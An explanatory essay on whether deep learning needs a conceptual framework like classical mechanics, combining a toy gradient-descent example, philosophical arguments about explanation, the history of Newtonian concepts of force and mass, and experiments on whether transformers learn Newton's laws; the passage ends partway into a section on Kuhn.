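# Does deep learning need a conceptual framework like classical mechanics, and what form would it take?

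## The question and the argument behind it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train a neural network on examples of a task instead of writing out the steps. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all built this way. The method is most useful for tasks whose steps nobody can write down. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) invite the reader to try writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by the pixel values of a photograph. They remark that people invented deep learning because such formulas are hard to write.

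Engineers can write down every operation in a trained network and every step of the training that produced it. They can also record any number at any moment, or change one value and run the whole thing again. As Simon and colleagues put it, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Yet nobody can say in simple terms why training works as well as it does, or work out from the numbers what a large network will do with an unfamiliar request. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly, and can measure and move each atom at will, but could still lack an account of the weather.

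One view is that deep learning lacks a conceptual framework, much as the study of motion did before the concepts of force and mass, and so has many measurements and rules but no concepts to connect them. A conceptual framework is a set of linked concepts, with rules for measuring and combining them, that people can use to describe and explain a whole class of systems. Classical mechanics, the physics that grew out of Newton's laws, is the standard example. Whether deep learning needs its own framework depends on a short argument, and judging that argument requires some knowledge of what training involves.

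### One network and one training step

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a number w₁ and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. The output unit multiplies what arrives by a second number, w₂. In symbols:

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the network's parameters, or weights. The hidden unit's value on a given input is its activation. Suppose that w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, and that the training data contain a single example, with input 2 and correct output 3. The activation is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 3. The loss measures how badly the network does. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (1 − 3)² = 4.

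Gradient descent is the rule that brings the loss down. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Calculus gives −8 for w₁ and −4 for w₂, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers it twice as fast. The rule moves each parameter against its gradient, by an amount proportional to a step size, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and w₂ from 1 to 1.2. The output for the input 2 is now 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16, and the loss has fallen from 4 to about 0.71. Writing θ for all the parameters together, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss, the step is:

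θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Training repeats this many times. Engineers train large networks, with billions of parameters in many layers, by a refined version of the same rule, and usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training, like the network's width (the number of units in a layer). Engineers improve performance on the training examples to achieve generalisation, which is good performance on examples that were not in the training data.

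Even in this toy example, the update rule doesn't make it obvious which solution training will reach. Infinitely many positive pairs of parameters have the product 1.5, and all of them fit the example perfectly. We can find the pair that training reaches by running the steps, but we can also calculate it directly. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, with the same factor in both. If the steps are very small, the two squares therefore grow by equal amounts, and w₁² − w₂² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Only one positive pair has this difference of squares and the product 1.5: w₁ ≈ 1.08 and w₂ ≈ 1.39. At the larger learning rate of 0.05, the difference drifts to −0.63 after the first step, so the calculation is only approximate. The constant follows from the update rule by elementary calculus, but it doesn't appear in the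 rule, so somebody has to think of looking for it.

### Equations, regularities, models and frameworks

People who argue over whether deep learning has a theory often mean different things by "theory". The update rule is an equation that determines the network's next state exactly, given its complete present state and the data.

An empirical regularity is a pattern that holds across many measurements, whether or not anyone knows why. Kepler's laws of planetary motion began as empirical regularities. The best-known regularities in deep learning are scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's loss to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. They hold over wide ranges, and engineers use them to plan. But as Simon and colleagues concede, no existing framework can reliably derive the exponents in these formulas from first principles in realistic settings.

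A model is a simplified description of one system, worked out in detail. Examples in physics are the hydrogen atom and the mass on a spring. One example in deep learning theory is the deep linear network, whose units multiply and add without setting negative values to zero. Much of its training can therefore be solved on paper. The two-parameter network behaves like a deep linear network as long as its hidden unit stays positive, and the constant w₁² − w₂² is a property of that model.

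A framework supplies the terms in which people build models and state regularities. Newtonian mechanics describes pendulums, planets and tides with the same few quantities, and a physicist who meets a new system knows how to measure and combine them. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Newton's second law is deep because force, mass and acceleration each mean something apart from the equation that joins them. The toy network's constant does not yet have that kind of independent meaning. It determines where two numbers end up, but the discussion so far does not identify what an engineer should measure in its place in a language model.

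The same essay observes that physicists tended to find special cases first and the more general law later, as with Newton's second law and special relativity, whereas deep learning researchers had the exact microscopic rule from the start. The essay treats this as grounds for optimism, since researchers don't have to infer a hidden law from noisy measurements. But it also means they can't hope for the usual kind of breakthrough, in which finding the fundamental equation clears up the confusion.

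### Predicting and explaining

A prediction states what will happen, and an explanation answers a question that begins with "why". Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, adds that we always explain a particular phenomenon, never an object. "Explaining the brain" is shorthand for explaining the very many separate things that brains do, and "explaining neural networks" is similar shorthand. This makes the opening puzzle somewhat less paradoxical. For Thompson, whether a network is a black box depends on the question. We can see which function it computes even when we can't see why that function handles new examples well.

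Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy. A listener may have good reasons to believe the prophecy, but they come from outside it, such as the oracle's track record. The content of an explanation can itself be a reason to believe it.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if something had been different. A log of the toy training run records that the parameters ended near 1.08 and 1.39, but only for that run. The constant quantity applies to many runs, including ones that never took place. If training had begun at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the difference of squares would have been +0.75 and the end values would have been swapped. It also follows from the form of the network that if w₁ had begun at −0.5, the hidden unit would have output zero, both gradients would have been zero, and the parameters would never have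 moved. Philosophers disagree about whether answering such questions is what makes something an explanation. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) lists counterfactual accounts of explanation, along with causal and law-based ones, as still under discussion. Sullivan does hold that an algorithm explains nothing by itself and begins to explain when someone uses it to answer a question about a phenomenon. A complete list of a network's parameters is such an algorithm, so by this standard it explains nothing until someone uses it that way.

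### The argument in four premises

The case for a new framework usually appears in pieces. The numbered version here is a reconstruction from works that each defend or attack part of it.

1. Good explanation needs concepts in which a system's regularities are simple.
2. Classical mechanics supplied such concepts for motion, and more data in the old terms would not have supplied them.
3. The present vocabulary of deep learning does not do this for the things people most want to explain.
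4. Neural networks have regularities simple enough for such concepts to exist.

So a mature science of deep learning needs a new conceptual framework.

The second premise is a precedent, meant to rule out the reply that patience and more measurements will be enough. The argument also depends heavily on the words "most want to explain" in the third premise. Engineers can already use a scaling law to predict how far the loss will fall with ten times the computing power, but they have nothing comparable to explain why a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a chatbot's answer. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion allows for two frameworks, one for how training proceeds and another for what trained networks compute.

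Support for the first premise comes from arguments about the limits of human minds. Thompson reports that the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording think any meaningful understanding of a network must compress into something a person can take in, such as a textbook. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, but add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Thompson, the premise's clearest critic, argues that the true explanation of a complex system may itself be complex, that a taste for simple theories may lead researchers away from it, and that later generations may easily handle what earlier ones found unintelligible.

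A more radical doubt comes from Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who also wrote a book on deep learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel contrasted general relativity with the protein program AlphaFold. General relativity has a few equations and explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit that it wasn't built to fit, while AlphaFold has roughly 100 million parameters. Nielsen offered three ways to regard AlphaFold. It may be a useful model but not an explanation, because explanations have few free parameters. It may contain many small explanations that researchers could extract. Or it may be a new type of object that should count as an explanation, because people can now do things with it, such as merging it with another model or distilling it into a smaller one. Nielsen pointed out that a physicist in 1920 who arrived at a hundred-page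 equation had to give up, whereas today's software can keep working on it and sometimes reaches a simple answer. If the third view is right, explanations had to be simple because people worked with pencil and paper, and the first premise is too strong. Nielsen called this possibility the most interesting of the three, but he said "We don't have the verbs yet" and did not claim to have established it.

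In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel offered a thought experiment that favours the second premise. He imagined that people in 1500 had deep learning but no modern astronomy, and trained a network on the recorded positions of the planets. Anyone who looked inside it for patterns might find one epicycle after another, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to a planet's path to fit the observations. Each would improve the fit, but none would put the sun at the centre. Nielsen disagreed in part, suggesting that a demand for ever simpler accounts might push such a system through its clumsy early stages to a better theory. Patel answered that the decisive change, from Ptolemy to Copernicus, did not make predictions more accurate at the time, so a procedure guided by step-by-step gains in accuracy would not have led to it. The exchange makes the premise plausible but does not test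 it, since the history is imagined and concerns the layout of the solar system more than the causes of motion.

The third premise has the most explicit defenders. In the 2019 talk *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, Arora argued that the usual picture of training as minimising one number misses things that happen along the way. In the toy network, for example, the loss is zero at every positive pair with product 1.5, so only the path of training, not the loss, can distinguish one such pair from another. Arora pointed to real cases, including networks that fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers better than classical algorithms do.

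Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and call for new words. They assume that people and machines categorize the world differently. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern for which humans have no concept. A good new word, in their account, is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. In a modest trial, they gave a language model new words for the length and variety of its responses, and for the model's own standard of a good response, and used these words in prompts to steer it. This adds individual words to a vocabulary but does not provide linked quantities with rules for measuring them, so the paper supports the third premise more than the conclusion.

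Hewitt and colleagues also respond to two opposing views. Some people think that existing words are sufficient, because a longer description can always replace a new term. The researchers partly concede this, but reply that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would make little progress, and would never arrive at "houseboat". Others think that an exact and complete map of a network's features and circuits would be enough. These are the main terms of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by finding the internal parts and steps that produce their behaviour, though researchers still dispute what a feature is. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map did not by itself give them a meaningful understanding of the animal. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect,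 because a wiring diagram lacks the connection strengths and activity that an engineer can read in full from an artificial network.

The disagreement is sharpest over the fourth premise. Simon and colleagues, who propose a physics-like "learning mechanics", hold that the obstacle is complexity and that the complexity conceals regularities. Among their evidence is the finding that image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. If design details matter so little, there may well be a description simpler than any one network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They present it as a conjecture that must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. That gives researchers a reason to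 hope it is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that we should not expect a general science of machine learning of the traditional mathematical kind. His reason is computational irreducibility, the idea that for many processes the only way to learn the result is to run every step. He thinks irreducibility is also part of why training succeeds, since irreducible processes are random enough in effect to keep the search from getting stuck. Wolfram does allow for limited pockets in which shortcuts exist. The two-parameter network lies in one of them, since a single constant replaces the whole run. Only measurement can settle how much of what matters in a network with billions of parameters lies in such pockets.

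## What classical mechanics added to the prediction of motion

Astronomers could predict where the planets would be before classical mechanics. The argument's first two premises rest on this fact and on the claim that the concepts of inertia, mass and force added something that better predictions would not have.

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler gave three rules for how the planets move. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when nearer the sun. The square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance r from the sun, or T² ∝ r³. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, and the square root of 141 is about 11.9, which is Jupiter's period in years.

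Physicists now call Kepler's rules laws, but his successors had less reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Isaac Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the planets' positions, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used the equal-areas rule. The positions Kepler calculated were sometimes wrong by a quarter of the Moon's width. In 1680, astronomers were mainly asking which method to prefer, not why Kepler's rules held. Better observations would have exposed errors in all seven methods, but astronomers could not have told from an error in the position of Mars what had caused it. Kepler's rules also did not cover falling stones, tides or comets, and like scaling laws they gave no cause for the patterns they described.

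### From orbital periods to a force

A body that moves round a circle at a steady speed v keeps changing direction, so it is always accelerating towards the centre. The size of this acceleration is v²/r. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published the theory of such motion in 1673, and Newton had worked it out independently in the 1660s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* relates. If we treat a planet's orbit as a circle, the planet covers a distance 2πr in the time T, so v = 2πr/T and

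a = v²/r = 4π²r/T²

By Kepler's third rule, T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Putting this in gives

a = 4π²r/(kr³) = (4π²/k) × 1/r²

The acceleration towards the sun therefore falls with the square of the distance. Jupiter's is about 1/27 of the Earth's, and 5.2² is 27.

So far the algebra has only rewritten Kepler's rule. We gain something new by applying the result to a case the rule doesn't cover, such as a falling stone. A stone near the ground is one Earth radius from the Earth's centre and accelerates at 9.8 m/s². The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. If the same pull reaches the Moon and weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 9.8/3600, or 0.00272 m/s². We can also calculate this acceleration from the orbit alone. With a radius of 382,000 km and a period of 27.3 days, 4π²r/T² is 0.00271 m/s². According to *Newton's two 'Moon-tests'*,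 Newton used the round figure of 60 radii in the first edition of his *Principia* (1687) and 60.4 in a later version of the test. The true average is 60.27, so rounding makes the match slightly closer here.

Kepler's third law compares the orbits of several bodies around the same centre. The Earth has only one natural moon, so the law could not have led to Newton's test comparing the Moon with falling bodies. The figure for falling bodies came from Huygens's work with pendulums, and Newton could use it in the same calculation as the Moon's orbit because both motions can be described by their acceleration.

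Newton also found a more sensitive test. If the force on a body in a nearly circular orbit varies as rⁿ, and θ is the angle between the orbit's farthest and nearest points, then

n = (180/θ)² − 3

An orbit that stays fixed has θ = 180 degrees, which gives n = −2 exactly. The Moon's orbit slowly turns, by about 3 degrees per revolution, so θ is 181.5 degrees and n is about −2.016. Newton attributed the extra 0.016 to the sun's pull, but his theory as he left it accounted for only about half of the turning. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut at first added a 1/r⁴ term to the law of gravity. About two decades after Newton's death, Clairaut showed that the sun's pull was enough to explain the turning without that term.

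Astronomers can correct a small error in a fitted curve by fitting a better one, but Newton's theory also lets them look for the error's source. In the theory, a planet's orbit would be an exact ellipse if the sun were at rest and the other planets did not pull on it, so any departure from an ellipse should have a source. Newton attributed the irregular motions of Jupiter and Saturn, for example, to their pull on each other. The theory also covered comets, and Newton suggested in the second edition of the *Principia* that the comet of 1682 was the comet of 1607 and would return about every 75 years.

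This supports the second premise, but it also changes how we should read the first. Newton thought the planets' motions were complicated. In a manuscript from the 1680s he wrote that "Each time a planet revolves it traces a fresh orbit", and he thought that no human mind could work out all the causes at once. The law of force is simple, and so is the ideal case in which only one force acts. A framework for deep learning could likewise succeed without making the behaviour of any real network simple.

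### Inertia, mass and force

Many medieval scholars explained the flight of a thrown stone by its impetus, a kind of inner push that the thrower had given it. On this view, motion itself needs a cause. Under the principle of inertia, a body left alone continues in a straight line at a steady speed, and only a change in its motion needs a cause. A theory of planetary motion therefore has to explain what bends a planet's path towards the sun, rather than what drives the planet along it.

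Before Newton's theory of gravity, the principle of inertia supported a different explanation of the planets' orbits. The philosopher Pierre Gassendi published the principle in 1641, and René Descartes used it to argue that whirlpools of unseen matter must hold the planets in orbit, since the planets would otherwise fly off. Writers before Newton assumed that anything departing from straight motion had met a material obstacle. Newton wrote only of an "impressed force" and left open how it acts.

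The second concept is mass, which Newton defined in *Philosophiae naturalis principia mathematica* as the quantity of matter that arises from density and bulk together. He added that we can know a body's mass by its weight, but the two are different quantities. A one-kilogram stone weighs 9.8 newtons on the ground. At the Moon's distance, the Earth would pull on it with only 0.0027 newtons, but it would be just as hard to speed up or slow down. Newton's pendulum experiments had shown that weight is proportional to mass at any one place. A body with twice the mass is pulled twice as hard but also resists acceleration twice as much, so it falls with the same acceleration. This is why Newton could compare the Moon's acceleration with a stone's without knowing the Moon's mass.

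Mass played no part in the basic laws of motion that the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed in 1671, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Physics*. By those laws, a pebble that hits a boulder at rest would carry the boulder along at the pebble's full speed. To reconcile this with experience, Leibniz had to suppose that bodies consist of many separate particles and that the pebble passes its motion to them one at a time.

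Force had the longest history of the three. Engineers and mathematicians already used it to work out when levers and balances would stay level. Huygens extended it to motion when he calculated the tension in a string that holds a whirling body. Newton considered the force on the body instead of the tension in the string, and then applied the idea to bodies with no string attached. According to his second law of motion, the change in a body's motion is proportional to the force on it. The mathematician Jacob Hermann printed the law as F = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, in 1716. That equation does not appear in any edition of Newton's *Principia*.

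Huygens accepted that an inverse-square force holds the planets in their orbits, but he called the idea of attraction between all bodies absurd. A French reviewer praised the *Principia* as mechanics and asked Newton to supply the physics. Both men accepted the mathematics but thought Newton had not explained gravity, because he gave no mechanism for it. By the end of the eighteenth century, the theory had accounted for so many irregularities that few researchers still objected. People had changed their view of what an explanation of motion had to include, and they could do the same for explanations of neural networks.

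### Does F = ma only define force?

If "force" just means mass times acceleration, then the second law, the central equation of mechanics, is only a definition, and no observation could conflict with it. Even if a body accelerated and nobody could find out why, we would have to say that a force was acting on it.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach made a related objection in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883). Newton defined mass by density and volume, which is circular if density is mass divided by volume. Newton can be defended, because people in his day measured density by comparing a substance's weight with that of an equal volume of water. Mach preferred to define mass using accelerations. If two bodies act only on each other, and body A accelerates at 1 m/s² while body B accelerates at 3 m/s² in the opposite direction, then A has three times the mass of B. Force is then only a name for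 the product of mass and acceleration.

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz had a different complaint, which *Hertz's Mechanics and a Unitary Notion of Force* reconstructs. When you swing a stone in a circle on a string, your hand pulls the stone inwards, and by Newton's third law the stone must pull your hand outwards equally hard. Textbooks of the time called this outward pull centrifugal force. Hertz argued that centrifugal force is only the stone's inertia, which the calculation has already counted as mass. He suspected that the laws contain two slightly different ideas of force. In the first two laws, a force acts on one body and changes its motion, while in the third a force always connects two bodies. The Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald replied that Hertz had forgotten that action and reaction fall on different bodies. This is unfair, since Hertz's own discussion places the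 reaction on the hand.

Hertz noticed that people kept asking about the "essence" of force but never about the essence of velocity. He thought this was because physicists had attached more relations to the word "force" than they could reconcile. The remedy, in his view, was to remove the contradictions rather than to find more facts about force. His own mechanics therefore started from space, time and mass alone. According to *Mechanics without Mechanisms*, it had a single basic law, that a free system keeps moving uniformly along the straightest path open to it, and Hertz derived a more consistent concept of force from this. But he had to assume hidden masses and rigid connections that nobody could observe, as *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* (2005) describes. The historian Max Jammer held that Hertz and Mach shared the aim of eliminating force from physics, a reading that *Mach and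 Hertz* examines. This goes too far for Hertz, who kept force as a derived quantity.

The usual reply to the charge that the second law is empty is that physicists can find the force in other ways. If a one-kilogram weight hanging at rest stretches a spring by 10 cm, the spring has a stiffness k of 98 newtons per metre. If we then lay the spring and the weight on a frictionless table, pull the weight to one side and let go, the second law gives a period of 2π√(m/k), or 0.63 seconds, which we could test with a stopwatch. If the prediction were wrong, we would not know at once whether to blame the second law or the assumption that the spring pulls in proportion to its stretch. But we couldn't simply adjust the force to fit, because we measured it when nothing was moving.

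Newton's contemporaries had evidence of this kind. Huygens measured the strength of gravity with ordinary pendulums and with a pendulum whose bob moves in a circle. Only the theory of the circular pendulum depends on Newton's first two laws. The two results agreed to four significant figures, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the strongest evidence for those laws in 1687. The third law adds the further restriction that nobody can invent a force to explain an awkward acceleration without naming a second body that the reaction acts on.

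The concept of force does not guarantee a simple force law. In the second book of the *Principia*, Newton tried to write the resistance of air and water as a sum of terms, each proportional to a power of the speed, with one term due only to the fluid's inertia. He timed pendulums as they slowed down and later dropped balls inside St Paul's Cathedral. No such sum can work, because resistance always comes from inertia and viscosity acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Newton achieved "merely a curve-fit" for resistance, though his methods were much like those that had succeeded with gravity. Good concepts helped only where there was a simple law to express, which is why the argument for a framework in deep learning needs its fourth premise.

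### Two quantities under one word

Descartes taught that God preserves the total "quantity of motion" in the world, which he measured by a body's size times its speed. He took no account of direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Leibniz's Philosophy of Physics* points out, so his quantity, m|v| in modern symbols, is not what physicists now call momentum. In 1686 Leibniz published a short argument that this was the wrong measure of a moving body's force.

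Lifting 1 unit of mass through 4 units of height takes as much effort as lifting 4 units of mass through 1, so the two bodies should arrive with equal force if they fall back down. Galileo had shown that the speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the height it falls, so in suitable units the light body arrives with speed 2 and the heavy one with speed 1. Descartes's measure, mass times speed, gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the light body and 4 × 1 = 4 for the heavy one. The measure mv² gives 1 × 2² = 4 and 4 × 1² = 4.

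Leibniz's deeper objection rested on the principle that an effect must equal its cause. Suppose the heavy body could give all its motion to the light one while Descartes's quantity stayed at 4. The light body would then have speed 4 and could rise to a height of 16. So 4 units of mass falling through 1 unit of height would lift 1 unit of mass through 16, four times what went in, and a perpetual motion machine would be possible. The entry *Leibniz, Gottfried Wilhelm* explains that Leibniz measured a body's force by its mass times the height to which it could rise. He called this *vis viva*, or living force. The argument also refuted his own laws of 1671.

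Leibniz was right about Descartes, but mv² did not replace every other measure. Suppose a body of mass 1 and speed 3 strikes a body of mass 2 at rest, and both are perfectly springy. The light body bounces back with speed 1 and the heavy one moves off with speed 2. Descartes's total, mass times speed, rises from 3 to 5. If we count the backward motion as negative, the total of mv is 3 both before and after. The total of mv² is also unchanged, at 9. The collision therefore conserves both momentum, which is mv, and kinetic energy, the energy of motion, which is half of mv².

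People could argue for so long about the "force" of a moving body because the word covered both momentum and kinetic energy. If the same braking force of 1 unit acts on the two fallen bodies, the light one stops after 2 units of time and the heavy one after 4, in proportion to their momentum. Both stop after 2 units of distance, because they have the same kinetic energy. Someone who measured the time would conclude that the heavy body has twice the force, while someone who measured the distance would conclude that the forces are equal. Newton's "force" was a third quantity, the push that the brake exerts on the body.

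More measurements of falling bodies could not settle the dispute while physicists used one word for two quantities, and they were slow to adopt separate names. According to the encyclopedia article *Vis viva*, Thomas Young was the first to use "energy" to mean vis viva, in 1807, and the factor of one half became standard largely through the work of Gaspard-Gustave Coriolis and Jean-Victor Poncelet between 1819 and 1839.

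### The same motions in other terms

Newton's three laws are enough to predict the motion of point masses when the forces on them are known. But for a pendulum with two weights on one rigid string, the laws don't determine the force along the string, so predicting its motion requires another principle. Mathematicians spent much of the eighteenth century arguing over which one to use.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's answer changed the basic quantities. His method describes a system by any set of numbers that fixes its position. A rigid body made of n points needs 3n ordinary coordinates, but six well-chosen numbers are enough, three for the place of one point and three for the body's orientation. The physicist then writes down one quantity for the whole system, L, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy (the energy that the system has because of its position, like that of a stretched spring).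 For each coordinate q, with rate of change q̇, the motion follows from

d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q

For a weight on a spring, L = ½mẋ² − ½kx², and the equation gives mẍ = −kx. This is Newton's second law for the weight, derived without specifying a force. In the nineteenth century William Rowan Hamilton restated the theory again, with positions and momenta as the basic quantities and the total energy as the function that determines how they change.

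All three versions describe the weight on the spring equally well, so we can't determine from its motion which quantities are truly basic. A theory of deep learning could therefore be comparable to mechanics without having a counterpart to force.

### Prediction without the concept

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's concepts. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned the positions into sequences totaling 20 billion tokens, the units such a network reads. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict each next position. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error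 from repeating the last known position.

They next fine-tuned the network, training it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect.

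As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same examples of forces. The search recovered the right law from the program's answers in all five samples. The program had an advantage because the transformer saw only positions, and in the main simulation a planet's mass barely affects its orbit. But the missing masses can't fully explain the transformer's failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned a force that falls off exponentially with distance.

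A smaller trial tested three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions from a solar system and ten true values of the force, without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. The trial is weak evidence about what language models can do now, because it covered only five solar systems and newer models have replaced all three.

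The training method mattered a great deal. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the earlier team had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and given each value its own token. The network then had to learn which values were next to each other, and it had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own small errors, and varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use.

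They then used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's activations matches some quantity. With a context of 100 positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of two positions, the result reversed, and the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999.

The arithmetic of a short time step makes this result less surprising. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

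next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, as inertia requires. To predict well, a network that sees only two positions has to compute the last term, and in this simulation the acceleration equals the force. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. They therefore gave the network some physics, though much less than earlier programs for finding laws had received.

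The networks with the longer context also made better predictions, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would have kept the networks that represented ellipses and discarded those that represented forces. This result gives some support to Patel's worry about a network that piles up epicycles. In both experiments, however, the planets did not disturb one another, so the main data lacked the small departures from ellipses that won over eighteenth-century astronomers. A network trained on those departures might be more likely to represent forces.

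Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find only what the researcher already knows to look for, and that their network never produces an equation. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a probe can detect a quantity the network doesn't use. The 2026 result therefore shows that training can make force easy to read from a network, but not that the network would use force in a new task.

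### A program that builds its own concepts

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach by building a program that stores every concept as an explicit formula. It starts with only positions and times from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including collisions and orbits. It searches for relations that hold in one experiment and tests them in others. A quantity that stays constant in one experiment becomes a new concept, which the program can use in later searches.

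The program's concept of mass includes a way to measure it. A ball's mass is the amount that a certain spring stretches when the ball hangs from it. In some runs, the program instead defined mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The first method measures how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, and the second measures how much the ball resists acceleration. The program found that the two numbers match and kept only one.

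The program also extended laws that failed in some cases. Kinetic energy stays constant when springy balls collide, but not when a ball hangs on a spring. The program looked for a simple term that would make the total constant again, and found the energy stored in the spring. On average it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy, the law of gravitation and, apart from a factor of 2, Newton's second law.

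Fang and colleagues describe this as discovery without prior physical knowledge, which is true only in a narrow sense. The program had no concept of mass or energy, but people had chosen the experiments and sorted the objects into balls, springs and slopes. They had also given it a language that could represent properties of a single object, such as mass. AI-Newton differs from the orbit-predicting transformers in both its varied experiments and its explicit concepts, so we can't tell from the comparison which made the difference. The comparison does suggest that variety matters because it makes general concepts more useful. A program given only orbits can use ellipses to describe them, but one that must also deal with springs and collisions saves work with a concept that applies to all of them.

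### What a comparable framework must provide

A framework for deep learning would not need a mechanism behind its basic quantities, since Newton had none for gravity. Nor would it need a single correct set of quantities or a simple formula for every system. To be comparable to classical mechanics, it would have to provide:

- quantities that researchers can measure in more than one way with the same result, as they can measure mass by hanging a body from a spring or by letting it oscillate;
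- a general law, together with separate laws for particular kinds of system, so that a measurement made in one setting can prove a prediction wrong in another;
- rules for combining the quantities, as physicists add the pulls of the sun and Jupiter to find the force on Saturn's moons or on a comet;
- derivations of the regularities that people already know, with the conditions under which each would hold exactly and an estimate of how far real cases will depart from it;
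- different terms for quantities that behave differently, even where everyone has been using one word;
- correct predictions for kinds of system that played no part in building it, as comets played none in Kepler's rules.

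## Conceptual revolutions in physics and whether deep learning awaits one

People who think neural networks need a new framework often call the study of them "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that sciences replace their basic concepts from time to time, and that Newton's mechanics was one of several such replacements. If he was right and his account fits deep learning, the problems with the field's current vocabulary may be a sign that its basic concepts are due to be replaced.

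### Kuhn's stages and the meaning of "mass"

In a young science, rival schools spend much of their effort arguing about theory, method and even what exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn thought this period ends when one school solves a problem so impressively that members of the other schools join it. The solution becomes a paradigm, a model piece of research that others imitate. Kuhn also used the word more broadly, for all the theories, methods, instruments and standards that the researchers then share.

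Kuhn called the next stage normal science. Researchers work on puzzles that resemble the model, and they expect each puzzle to have a solution. They don't test the shared theory, and when they can, they ignore or explain away results that don't fit it. Kuhn used the term "anomalies" for results they can't ignore or explain away. When enough serious anomalies build up, researchers lose confidence and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

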